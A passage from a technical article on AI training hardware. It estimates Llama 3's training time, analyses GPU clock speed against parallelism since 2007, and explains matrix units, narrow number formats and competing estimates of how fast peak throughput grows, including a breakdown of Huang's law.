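| Matrix products | 3.48 s |
| Attention | 0.16 s |
| Tensor-parallel all-reduces | 0.53 s |
| Pipeline bubble (12%) | 0.49 s |
| Exchange of gradients and weights between copies | 0.38 s |
| Total | about 5.0 s |

Meta planned for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 15.6 trillion tokens by the simple rule. At 5.0 seconds per step, the run takes 54 days without failures. If failures take up 10% of the elapsed time, it takes 60 days.

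Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for this model, or 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The prediction is 23% too short. Some of the GPU-hours may belong to later fine-tuning, but most of the error comes from the step time. A step takes 6.7 seconds at the measured 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, with attention counted in full as in the usual MFU formula. The prediction leaves out the many small operations between matrix products, as well as slow GPUs, uneven work between stages and clock speeds lowered by heat. vTrain's predictions for real clusters were too short by similar amounts.

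With the measured throughput instead of the predicted one, the identity gives 73 days without failures and 81 days if failures take up 10% of the time, and the reported 78 days lies between the two. So the FLOP count and the identity work well, and the hard part is predicting utilisation before the run.

*MLSYSIM* (2026) tests such formulas for a different purpose, choosing the layout. Given the model and the cluster, its search arrived at the same 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline split that Meta used.

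### Utilisation in 2025 and 2026

Newer training runs often use 8-bit formats for much of their arithmetic, which have twice the peak of 16-bit formats. The table therefore shows throughput per GPU and compares it with both peaks. BF16 is a 16-bit format with the same peak as FP16, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and 2,250 trillion for the Blackwell chips. The first row is from 2024, for comparison.

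| Model | GPUs | Number format | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | BF16 | 400 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200s, about 1,000 or fewer | 8-bit | 1,048 | 47% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300s, about 1,000 or fewer | 8-bit | 1,233 | 55% | 27% |
| Beam | B300s | Measured against BF16 | 473 | 21% | – |

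The DeepSeek-V3 throughputs are benchmark results from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training software. The benchmark forced the model to send equal numbers of tokens to all experts. In a real run, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs that hold those experts delay the rest. The figure for Beam is the MFU during steady training, but slow restarts lowered the average MFU to 18%.

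*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also compares 8-bit runs with the BF16 peak and warns that the result doesn't measure utilisation of the FP8 peak. The GB300's 55% of the BF16 peak is only 27% of the FP8 peak, though it looks better than Llama 3's 41%.

Going from the H100 to the GB200 raised DeepSeek-V3's throughput by a factor of 2.8, although the peak rose by a factor of only 2.3. Faster connections are a likely reason. Up to 72 GB200s can share one NVLink network, while each H100 server in Meta's cluster connects eight GPUs. For a mixture-of-experts model, the larger network keeps much more of the traffic off the slow links. The Olmo-core researchers trained on up to 512 B300s in groups of eight, and they list the smaller group size among several differences that prevent a direct comparison with NVIDIA's results.

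### More speed from the same chips

Software can raise utilisation without hardware changes. The 29% gain that Korthikanti and colleagues achieved sped up training as much as adding about 640 A100s to their 2,240 would have. Most of the gain came from avoiding repeated computation. In a test with a smaller model, full recomputation added 39% to the time for one layer, compared with 4% for their method.

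Choosing a better layout usually brings a smaller gain. The vTrain researchers searched for alternatives to three published layouts and ran both versions on real A100s. The new layouts were 3% to 9% faster on the same number of GPUs. For a model with 530 billion parameters, the researchers also used their simulator to find a layout that needed 2,016 GPUs instead of 2,240. Training would take two days longer but cost $8.62 million instead of $9.01 million. Nobody ran that layout at full scale, and a saving of 4% is smaller than the simulator's typical error.

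Better kernels, such as FlashAttention-3, also speed up training, and AI systems now find such improvements too. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had made an important matrix kernel 23% faster on Google's own chips. This shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. The two figures are consistent with the kernel taking up about 5% of the training time. An AI system would therefore have to improve many kernels, or the communication between chips, to match the 29% from avoiding recomputation.

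## Why clock speed rose little while parallelism grew

Better software can only bring a chip closer to its peak throughput. Raising that peak requires more SMs, more work per SM per cycle or a faster clock. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has about 2,900 times the peak throughput of the Tesla C870, the company's datacentre GPU of 2007, but its clock is less than 1.5 times as fast.

### What a clock cycle limits

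In each cycle, signals leave one row of storage cells, pass through a chain of logic gates and settle in the next row. The next cycle can't start until the slowest chain has finished. A cycle lasts 741 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on the C870 and 505 on the H100.

Designers can shorten the chains by splitting a calculation into more stages. Every extra stage needs its own storage cells, though, and the result takes more cycles to come out. A higher supply voltage also helps, because it makes transistors switch faster, but it costs power:

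power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Capacitance is the amount of charge the circuits hold per volt. Activity is the share of that capacitance the chip charges in an average cycle. The formula leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off.

A 20% faster clock and 20% more SMs each raise peak throughput by 20%. But if the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock, power grows with the cube of the clock, so the faster clock takes 1.73 times the power, while the extra SMs take only 1.2 times.

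### Dennard scaling and its end

For decades, chipmakers could raise clock speeds without increasing the power used per square millimetre of chip. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, describing what is now called Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor s and the voltage falls by the same factor, the transistor switches s times as fast and uses 1/s² of the power. Since s² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per square millimetre stays the same.

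The table applies the power formula to that case and to two others in which the voltage no longer falls.

| | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/s | 1/s | 1/s |
| Voltage | 1/s | 1 | 1 |
| Clock | s | s | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/s² | 1 | 1/s |
| Transistors per mm² | s² | s² | s² |
| Power per mm² | 1 | s² | s |

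Leakage current limited how far the supply voltage could fall. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But each reduction of about 0.1 volts in the threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through a transistor that is off. By about 2005, chipmakers could no longer accept the extra leakage, and supply voltages have fallen only slowly since.

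When s is 1.4, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubles in a single generation. Power per square millimetre also doubles in the middle column, but rises by only 40% in the last. GPU makers mostly followed the last column, using the new transistors to add arithmetic units while keeping nearly the same clock speed. This suited the programs that GPUs run. For example, our matrix product of side 8,192 has 67 million independent output entries, so there is always work for extra units.

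The H100 has 70 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the C870, which makes the scaling factor s about 8.4. If Dennard scaling had held between the two chips, the H100 would run at 11 GHz and use about 290 watts. It actually runs at up to 1.98 GHz and uses up to 700 watts.

### From the C870 to Rubin

In this table, a core is a unit that performs one FP32 multiply-add per cycle. The first two chips ran at a fixed clock. For the others, the table gives the boost clock, which is the chip's highest rated speed on its datasheet.

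| Chip | Year | Cores | Clock | Transistors | Die area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 128 | 1.35 GHz | 0.68 billion | 484 mm² | 171 W |
| C2050 | 2010 | 448 | 1.15 GHz | 3.0 billion | 529 mm² | 238 W |
| K40 | 2013 | 2,880 | 0.88 GHz | 7.1 billion | 551 mm² | 235 W |
| P100 | 2016 | 3,584 | 1.48 GHz | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 300 W |
| V100 | 2017 | 5,120 | 1.53 GHz | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 300 W |
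| A100 | 2020 | 6,912 | 1.41 GHz | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 16,896 | 1.98 GHz | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 700 W |
| B200 | 2024 | 18,944 | about 1.9 GHz | 208 billion | two dies | up to 1,200 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 28,672 | about 2.4 GHz | 336 billion | two compute dies | 2,300 W |

The C870's clock and power come from a board specification by NVIDIA (2008), and the C2050's clock comes from NVIDIA's *Tesla C2050 and Tesla C2070 Computing Processor Board*. The H100's clock can be calculated from its core count and its FP32 peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s.

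Rubin is the newest of these chips on sale. NVIDIA announced on November 17, 2026 that the first systems built around it had shipped. The figures in its row are the least certain. NVIDIA says Rubin has 224 SMs, and the core count assumes 128 cores per SM, as on Blackwell. The clock is an estimate based on figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and the power figure comes from a press report.

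The H100 has 132 times as many cores as the C870 and 117 times as many transistors. The number of transistors per core therefore fell slightly, from 5.3 million to 4.7 million, even though the H100's total includes its matrix units and a 50 MB L2 cache. So NVIDIA used the additional transistors to add more cores.

The step from the C2050 to the K40 shows the trade of clock speed for parallelism most clearly. On the older chips, the cores ran at about twice the clock of the surrounding circuits, which saved chip area because fewer cores could do the same work. With the K40's generation, NVIDIA dropped the doubled clock and built many more cores. The K40's clock was 24% lower than the C2050's, but its FP32 peak was 4.9 times as high for about the same power.

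### Two peaks for the C870

A comparison that starts with the C870 needs the right peak for it, and NVIDIA's launch figure is too high. With 128 cores and two FLOP per multiply-add, the peak is

128 × 2 × 1.35 billion = 345.6 billion FLOP/s.

At the launch, The Register (2007) reported NVIDIA's claim of 518 billion FLOP per second. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *8800GTX:345GFlops or 518GFlops?*, gets this number by counting an extra multiplication per core per cycle, for three FLOP instead of two. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, attributes the extra multiplications to the special function units.

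Programs could rarely use the extra multiplication. In Beyond3D's *Measured Performance Discussion*, testers of the same chip design reported that it never showed up in general graphics work. A reply to Knax in *Where do all the little FLOPS come from?* gives the peak for computing programs as about 346 billion floating-point operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use this lower figure, which is better for comparing the C870 with later chips.

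### Dividing the growth into clock and work per cycle

Growth in the clock and growth in FLOP per cycle multiply to give the growth in peak throughput. Their logarithms add up, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

clock's share = ln(growth in clock) / ln(growth in peak throughput).

The C870 has 16 SMs, each performing 16 FLOP per cycle. An H100 has 132, each performing 256 FLOP per cycle on its ordinary cores or 4,096 on its matrix units.

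| From the C870 to the H100 | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, matrix units |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in peak throughput | 194 times | 2,863 times |
| Clock | 1.47 times (7.3%) | 1.36 times (3.8%) |
| Number of SMs | 8.25 times (40.1%) | 8.25 times (26.5%) |
| FLOP per SM per cycle | 16 times (52.7%) | 256 times (69.7%) |

The C870 had no matrix units and no FP16 arithmetic, so both columns start from its FP32 peak. The clock grows less in the second column because the H100's matrix units run at a lower boost clock than the rest of the chip. That boost clock is somewhere between 1.76 and 1.90 GHz, which puts the clock's share of the growth between 3.3% and 4.3%. Using NVIDIA's peak of 518 billion floating-point operations per second for the C870 raises the share only from 3.8% to 4.0%.

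The choice of starting chip affects the clock's share much more. The K40 had an unusually slow clock, so starting there raises the share to 32% for FP32 and 14% for FP16. The C870's cores already ran at a doubled clock, which left less room for later growth. "A few per cent" is therefore right for the whole period but too low for the years since 2013.

The clock has also contributed more to the latest generation. SemiAnalysis attributes Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in dense 4-bit arithmetic to 1.4 times as many SMs, twice the work per SM per cycle and a 25% faster clock. By the same logarithms, the clock accounts for 18% of that gain. This share is probably a little too high, because SemiAnalysis counts all 160 SMs on Blackwell's dies, while the B200 has only 148 working ones. With fewer SMs, Blackwell must run at a higher clock to reach the same peak, so Rubin's clock increase is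 smaller.

### A survey of 1,929 GPUs

The largest survey of older chips, *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019), instead concludes that rising clock speed was the most important factor in the growth of GPU performance. It covers 1,929 GPUs released since 2000 and reports that clocks tripled from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz.

The paper's figures don't support the claim. The paper puts the fastest GPUs of 2019 at 16 trillion FLOP/s, 46 times the C870's peak. If clock speed had tripled, everything else would have contributed a factor of 15, and clock speed would account for 29% of the growth on a log scale.

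Clocks may not have tripled. The specification page *NVIDIA Tesla C870 Graphics Card* lists a "GPU clock" of 600 MHz and a separate clock of 1,350 MHz for the cores. If Sun and colleagues recorded the 600 MHz figure for chips of this generation, the core clock, which sets the speed of arithmetic, rose by only about a third.

The paper's largest reported jump in clock speed came around 2016, when NVIDIA's clocks rose from 1,216 MHz on the GTX 980 to 1,733 MHz on the GTX 1080. The GTX 1080 used FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around the channel and reduces leakage, which probably explains much of the jump. Both numbers are boost clocks, although the paper's stated method uses only base clocks.

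Expensive and cheap GPUs released in the same year tend to have similar clock speeds, so the expensive ones must get most of their extra performance from doing more work per cycle. In regressions on GPU specifications, core count also predicts performance far better than clock speed does.

Sun and colleagues concluded that Dennard scaling had largely held until the 7-nanometre chips, then the newest, which had unusually high power per area, though their data included only eight of these chips. Their range of 1.2 to 1.8 watts per square millimetre for most generations also looks too high, since the C870 uses 0.35 and the V100 0.37.

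Power density rose more clearly in later chips, from 0.48 watts per square millimetre in the A100 to 0.86 in the H100. In 2019, only three GPUs in the survey, all from AMD, had a power rating above 300 watts, and Sun and colleagues attributed this limit to air and water cooling. NVIDIA's flagships have since far exceeded 300 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the power rating of each year's top NVIDIA datacentre GPU grew by an average of 8.6% a year from 2007 to 2025.

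### Base, boost and sustained clocks

A modern GPU changes its clock speed while it runs. The base clock is the speed the manufacturer expects the chip to hold under a heavy load within its power rating. The boost clock is higher, and the chip reaches it only when it has power and cooling to spare. The sustained clock is the speed the chip settles at while running a particular program.

Manufacturers calculate the peak performance on a datasheet at the boost clock, which a chip can't hold for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues still measured progress by these peaks because no set of programs has benchmark results for every chip back to 2007.

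Measured utilisation depends on the clock speed used to calculate the peak. NVIDIA's matrix library reached 72% of the H100's datasheet peak, which assumes a clock of 1.83 GHz. If the power limit had held the chip's matrix units to 1.5 GHz, the kernel's maximum speed would have been 18% lower, and the library would have reached 88% of it. A programmer who saw only the 72% might then look for waste in the kernel, even though the power limit caused most of the gap.

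The values in the matrices also affect clock speed. A circuit uses most of its switching power when bits change between 0 and 1. If a matrix contains only zeros, few bits change, so the activity term in the power formula falls and the chip can keep a higher clock. If power grows with the cube of the clock, data that reduces power by 20% at a given clock lets a chip at its power limit run about 8% faster. A benchmark that multiplies zeros can run faster than the same kernel will with real weights and activations.

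Raising the power limit also raises the sustained clock, but not by much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, NVIDIA increased Rubin's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to allow higher boost clocks and more memory bandwidth. By the cube rule, this 28% increase in power would raise the clock by about 8.5%, even if none of it went to memory.

Datacentre operators can instead lower clock speeds to fit more GPUs into the same power budget. In its description of Rubin, NVIDIA says its power management software lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs by running each at a more efficient setting. With 40% more GPUs, each would get 71% of its former power. By the cube rule, its clock would fall by 11%, and total throughput would rise by 25%. The real gain depends on the site, because the software also recovers power that the operator had set aside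 but wasn't using.

### Caches and steps that can't run in parallel

The split may understate the value of a faster clock, because it measures only peak throughput. An SM can read a limited number of bytes per cycle from its L1 cache and shared memory, so a faster clock also raises that bandwidth. Unlike adding SMs, raising the clock also speeds up sequences in which each step needs the previous result.

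In the simplest case, a chain of dependent additions, each addition on chips of the C870's generation had to wait 24 cycles, or about 18 nanoseconds, for the previous result. On an H100 it waits 4 cycles, or 2 nanoseconds. The faster clock shortened the wait by a factor of 1.5, and the lower cycle count shortened it by a factor of 6, so the clock accounts for 18% of the improvement on a log scale. That is more than its share of the gain in peak throughput, but NVIDIA still achieved most of the reduction in waiting time by redesigning the core.

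The wait for main memory depends largely on the memory itself, so a faster clock shortens it much less. The waits Volkov measured on five chips differed by less than 40%.

Clock speed accounts for more of the speedup when a program has some serial work. Suppose that a program on the C870 spends 10% of its time on steps that can't run in parallel and the rest on work that can use every core. With 132 times as many cores and the same clock, it would run 9.4 times as fast. A clock 1.47 times as fast would speed up both parts, making the program 13.7 times as fast overall. The clock's share of that speedup is 15%, twice its share of the growth in FP32 peak. The share is lower if part of the serial time is spent waiting for memory.

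Training involves large matrix products with plenty of parallel work, so the split of peak throughput between clock speed and parallelism is a reasonable guide there. Generating text for one user is much more sensitive to delays. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA listed time to first token and interaction speed among Rubin's main design targets when it presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference in 2026.

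Rubin also reduces these delays in ways other than its faster clock. According to NVIDIA, a kernel can start work as soon as the data it needs from the previous kernel is ready, without waiting for a larger part of that kernel to finish. The matrix units also process twice as much of the K dimension in each step, so a product that took four steps along K on Blackwell takes two on Rubin.

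## Matrix units, narrower numbers and the growth of peak throughput

An H100's SM performs 16 times as many FLOP per cycle in FP16 on its matrix units as in FP32 on its ordinary cores. The speedup comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction and using fewer bits per number. Three estimates of how fast GPUs improve, 36%, 62% and 138% a year, differ mostly because researchers count these two sources of speedup differently.

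### Sixty-four multiply-adds in one step

Before an ordinary core can multiply, the SM has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the inputs from registers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist William Dally (2023) estimates that these steps take about 30 picojoules on an old 45-nanometre process, about 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by the FP16 multiply-add itself.

A matrix unit spreads that overhead over many operations. The first version, in the V100, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the result to a third matrix. The product has 16 entries and each is a sum of four products, so the unit does 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, per cycle. NVIDIA's earlier Maxwell and Pascal generations spread the overhead over fewer operations, using a dot-product instruction that does four multiplications and four additions.

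| Instruction | FLOP | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead as share of total energy | Total energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
| Dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| 4 × 4 matrix product | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |

Dally's slide lists overheads of 2,000%, 500% and 22%. The first two are relative to the arithmetic, but the last seems to be a share of the total, so the table gives all three as shares of the total. Either way, the matrix instruction uses about a fourteenth of the energy per operation.

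A matrix unit also reads less data. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds, which would read 128 numbers to multiply if done separately, but the matrices contain only 32 numbers. Each number is reused more often when the matrices are larger, and NVIDIA has enlarged the unit with each datacentre generation, up to 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle in Blackwell.

On the V100, the matrix units raised the FP16 peak from 31 trillion FLOP/s on the ordinary cores to 125 trillion.

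### Why halving the bits roughly doubles the speed

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. To multiply two such numbers, the hardware adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions. As in long multiplication, it combines every digit of one fraction with every digit of the other, so the size of the multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits.

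The significand of an FP32 number has 24 bits, counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, and that of an FP16 number has 11. The square rule predicts that an FP32 multiplier is (24/11)², or 4.8, times as large as an FP16 multiplier. Dally's figures for real circuits are 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometres, a ratio of 4.7.

Throughput usually only doubles, though. One reason is that matrix units typically keep their running totals in FP32 even when the inputs are narrower, so the adders don't shrink. An FP32 adder takes up 4,184 square micrometres. Together, a multiplier and adder take up 11,884 square micrometres for FP32 inputs and 5,824 for FP16 inputs, a ratio of 2.04. A real matrix unit arranges its adders differently, so the close match with a factor of two is partly luck.

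The same factor follows more directly from data movement. The wires between registers and arithmetic units carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so halving the bits per number lets them carry twice as many numbers.

### The formats, from FP32 to FP4

The table shows the main number formats with their peak dense throughput on NVIDIA's B300. The FP32 figure is for ordinary cores, and the others are for matrix units.

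| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Peak on a B300 (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 80 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1,125 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2,250 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2,250 |
| FP8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 448 or 57,344 | 4,500 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 14,000 |

TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the matrix unit uses only 19 of them. BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision. The range helps in training because gradients can be too small for FP16 to represent. FP8 comes in two versions, one with more precision and one with more range.

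On the B300, peak throughput rises 14-fold from FP32 to TF32, mostly because the work moves to the matrix units. It then doubles with each halving of the bit width down to FP8, but rises 3.1-fold from FP8 to FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues single out the B300 as an exception to the doubling rule.

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Block scaling makes it usable by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.03. A scale factor of 0.005 maps it to 6, and a weight of 0.012 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.010. If the whole layer shared one scale factor, a single weight of 0.6 would raise that factor to 0.1, and 0.012 would round to zero.

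NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Smaller groups would fit the numbers better but add more scale factors.

Dally (2026), in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, describes a second technique, clipping, which sets every weight beyond a chosen limit to that limit. Most weights in a network are close to zero, so clipping causes large errors in only a few outliers. In his example, the 16 levels that four bits allow are 0.107 apart over the range from −0.8 to 0.8. Clipping at ±0.2 reduces the spacing to 0.027, about what six bits would give over the full range. Dally says that four bits with the best clipping point are almost as accurate as six.

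### Sparsity

Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to use this to speed up computation. If the zeros left by removed connections can be anywhere, some multipliers get much more work than others, and hardware works best when the work is divided evenly. NVIDIA's pattern of two zeros in every four weights solves this because each group of four needs exactly two multiplications.

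SemiAnalysis calls NVIDIA's habit of quoting peak throughput with sparsity the first rule of "Jensen Math", after chief executive Jensen Huang, and adds that no one uses sparsity. That last claim is probably an exaggeration, at least for running trained networks.

### Which formats can train a large model

A narrow format that represents a trained network well can still fail during training, because small rounding errors can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps. Training programs therefore use narrow numbers only as inputs to matrix products, and apply updates to a more precise copy of the weights.

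DeepSeek's tests are strong evidence for training in FP8. Before training its V3 model mostly in FP8, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. For each model, the training loss (the error that training reduces) differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats.

FP4 can train a model almost as well as FP8. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a model of 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix products in NVFP4. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. Its loss was up to about 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and about 1.5% higher at the end, and the researchers had to keep roughly a sixth of the linear layers in BF16. Later that year, NVIDIA said it was using NVFP4 to train the larger models in its Nemotron 3 family.

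Training runs in 2026 varied in the precision they used. NVIDIA's benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB200 and GB300 used FP8, even though both chips support FP4. FP8 is therefore a safe basis for estimating training throughput, while peak FP4 throughput still overstates what most runs can use.

### 62%, 36% or 138% a year

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to their peak throughput. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, did the same for machine learning chips from many manufacturers. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, is a looser claim about how fast NVIDIA's chips improve at AI work.

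| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs | Dense FP16, on matrix units where available | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | FP16 with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The best GPU of each year | Dense FP16, on matrix units where available | 69% | 1.32 years |
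| Epoch AI | Machine learning chips from many makers | FP16, often on ordinary cores | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Huang's law, 2024 version | Five NVIDIA generations | The narrowest format, with sparsity | 138% | 0.8 years |

Over ten years, 36% a year gives a factor of 22, 62% gives 124, and 138% gives almost 6,000.

**Choice of chips.** Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that a trend should follow the chips most firms use, and that Epoch AI's broader set gives too much weight to rare ones. Epoch AI includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable model, or if its maker clearly designed it for machine learning, so its set includes Google's TPUs, which have trained many leading models. Neither trend weights chips by sales, and the NVIDIA set includes 14 chips from the Kepler generation alone, several of them nearly identical.

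The manufacturer seems to matter less than this argument implies. In Epoch AI's table, the peak throughput of Google's TPUs rose from 45 trillion FLOP/s in 2017 to 920 trillion in 2024, or 54% a year. NVIDIA's matrix-unit peak also grew 54% a year from the V100 to the B200.

Including consumer chips affects the growth estimate more. In a study that Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, Baily and colleagues found growth of only 23% a year in a database that includes laptop and gaming GPUs. Baily and colleagues also left out matrix units, so the choice of chips explains only part of the low figure.

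**Pooling ordinary cores and matrix units** explains most of the gap between 62% and 36%. The P100 of 2016 had no matrix units and reached 21 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. The H100 reaches about 130 trillion on its ordinary cores and 990 trillion on its matrix units. Growth between the two chips is therefore 33% a year on ordinary cores, close to Epoch AI's figure, and 82% a year if the H100 is measured on its matrix units.

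Del Sozzo and colleagues defend the switch by arguing that the two kinds of unit compete for chip area. A designer can add more of one by removing some of the other, so tracking either alone misses the trade-off. The argument for separating them is that NVIDIA could introduce matrix units only once, so a trend that includes this jump describes the past correctly but exaggerates what the same methods will deliver next. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports the gain separately. In a set of 47 chips, FP16 on matrix units was on average about eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, which equals seven years of ordinary FP32 growth.

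For training compute, pooling is the better choice, because training runs do most of their arithmetic on matrix units. Epoch AI also doesn't consistently separate ordinary-core speeds from matrix-unit speeds. Its FP16 series lists the H100 at its ordinary-core speed but the B200 at its matrix-unit speed, which makes the B200 look 17 times as fast as the H100 when it is really 2.3 times as fast. Errors like this probably make the 36% figure too high for ordinary cores alone.

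NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for those years. This is reasonable because FP32 was the fastest format available for training, but it means their FP16 trend includes the switch from 32 bits to 16. They also count TF32 as FP32, although it has no more digits of precision than FP16. Counting it this way helps explain why their FP32 trend shows growth of 51% a year, while the figure they quote from Epoch AI is 28%.

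Huang's law mixes number formats more freely, using the narrowest one each chip supports. The argument for this is that users do move to narrower formats, and a chip produces more text per second when it runs a language model in FP4. But formats can't keep narrowing indefinitely, since going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

Epoch AI has also used a compromise measure that multiplies a chip's throughput by the bit width of the number format, so an FP4 operation counts for a quarter of an FP16 one. By this measure the GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100, an increase of roughly 80% a year.

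### Taking apart the thousandfold claim

Huang's law has never had a fixed definition. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA blog post by Merritt, credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 newspaper column that defines the law only as performance more than doubling every two years, or growing by at least 41% a year. A table by Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 1.08 years, or growth of 90% a year.

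The highest rate comes from Huang's 2024 speech at the Computex trade show. According to IoT World Today, he said that AI computing had increased 1,000 times in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on Pascal, the P100's generation, to 20,000 trillion on Blackwell. The first number is dense FP16 and the second is sparse FP4. The Decoder pointed out at the time that much of the gain came from lower precision. The contributions are easy to remove one by one:

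| Step | Blackwell figure (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain over the P100 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 20,000 | 1,053 times | 139% |
| Without sparsity | 10,000 | 526 times | 119% |
| In FP16 instead of FP4 | 2,500 | 132 times | 84% |
| One die instead of two | 1,250 | 66 times | 69% |

The last step is the most debatable. Software treats Blackwell's two dies as one GPU, and they are sold together, but the second die raises throughput by doubling the amount of silicon, which isn't evidence that the silicon got better.

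Most of the remaining factor of 66 comes from matrix units. The P100 performs 14,336 FP16 FLOP per cycle on its 3,584 cores. One Blackwell die has 74 working SMs that each perform 8,192, for a total of about 606,000, or 42 times as many. A higher clock speed accounts for the other factor of about 1.6.

### Dally's breakdown

Dally broke down a different thousandfold gain, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. In his 2026 lecture, he extended the comparison to Blackwell, for a gain of 5,000 times. He didn't give a figure for complex instructions there, so the 13 in the table is the total gain divided by the product of the other factors.

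| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share on a log scale | Kepler to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower numbers | 16 times | 40% | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 37% | about 13 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 13% | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 10% | 2 times |
| Second die | – | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 100% | 5,000 times |

These shares depend on how the gain from narrower numbers is measured. Dally credits each halving of the bits with a factor of four, because a multiplier half as wide uses about a quarter of the energy, but peak throughput usually only doubles. Measured by peak throughput, going from 32 bits to 8 accounts for a factor of 4 instead of 16, and its share falls from 40% to 20%. Dally's figure of 32 for Blackwell also doesn't quite follow his rule, since three halvings at almost four times each would give nearly 64.

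The small share credited to manufacturing has the same problem. Dally measures it by performance per watt, which improved little. But the H100 has 7.6 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the K40, a chip of the K20X's generation, and NVIDIA needed those transistors to build the matrix units. Measuring by area would credit manufacturing with much more.

The same reductions can be applied to his thousandfold gain as to Huang's. Removing the gain from sparsity leaves a factor of 500, and removing a factor of two for each of two halvings in the number of bits leaves 125, or 62% a year over ten years. Both NVIDIA claims, once corrected, are therefore in the same range as the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, though all of these estimates rely on many of the same chips.

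### What FP64 lost

Scientific programs such as climate models often need FP64, which stores each number in 64 bits with 53 binary digits of precision. By the square rule, an FP64 multiplier takes up 23 times the area of an FP16 multiplier. AI work doesn't need the extra digits, so FP64 units are an obvious thing to cut.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP64 throughput grew by 40% a year on GPUs with many FP64 cores and by 20% on those with few. Among NVIDIA's GPUs, it peaked in 2022 with the H100, at 67 trillion FLOP/s. The B300 reaches just over 1 trillion, so a program limited by FP64 arithmetic would run far more slowly on it than on the H100. AMD kept its FP64 units, and its MI355X of 2025 has 63 times the B300's FP64 peak. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list 33 trillion, about half the H100's peak.

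### The newest chips against the trend

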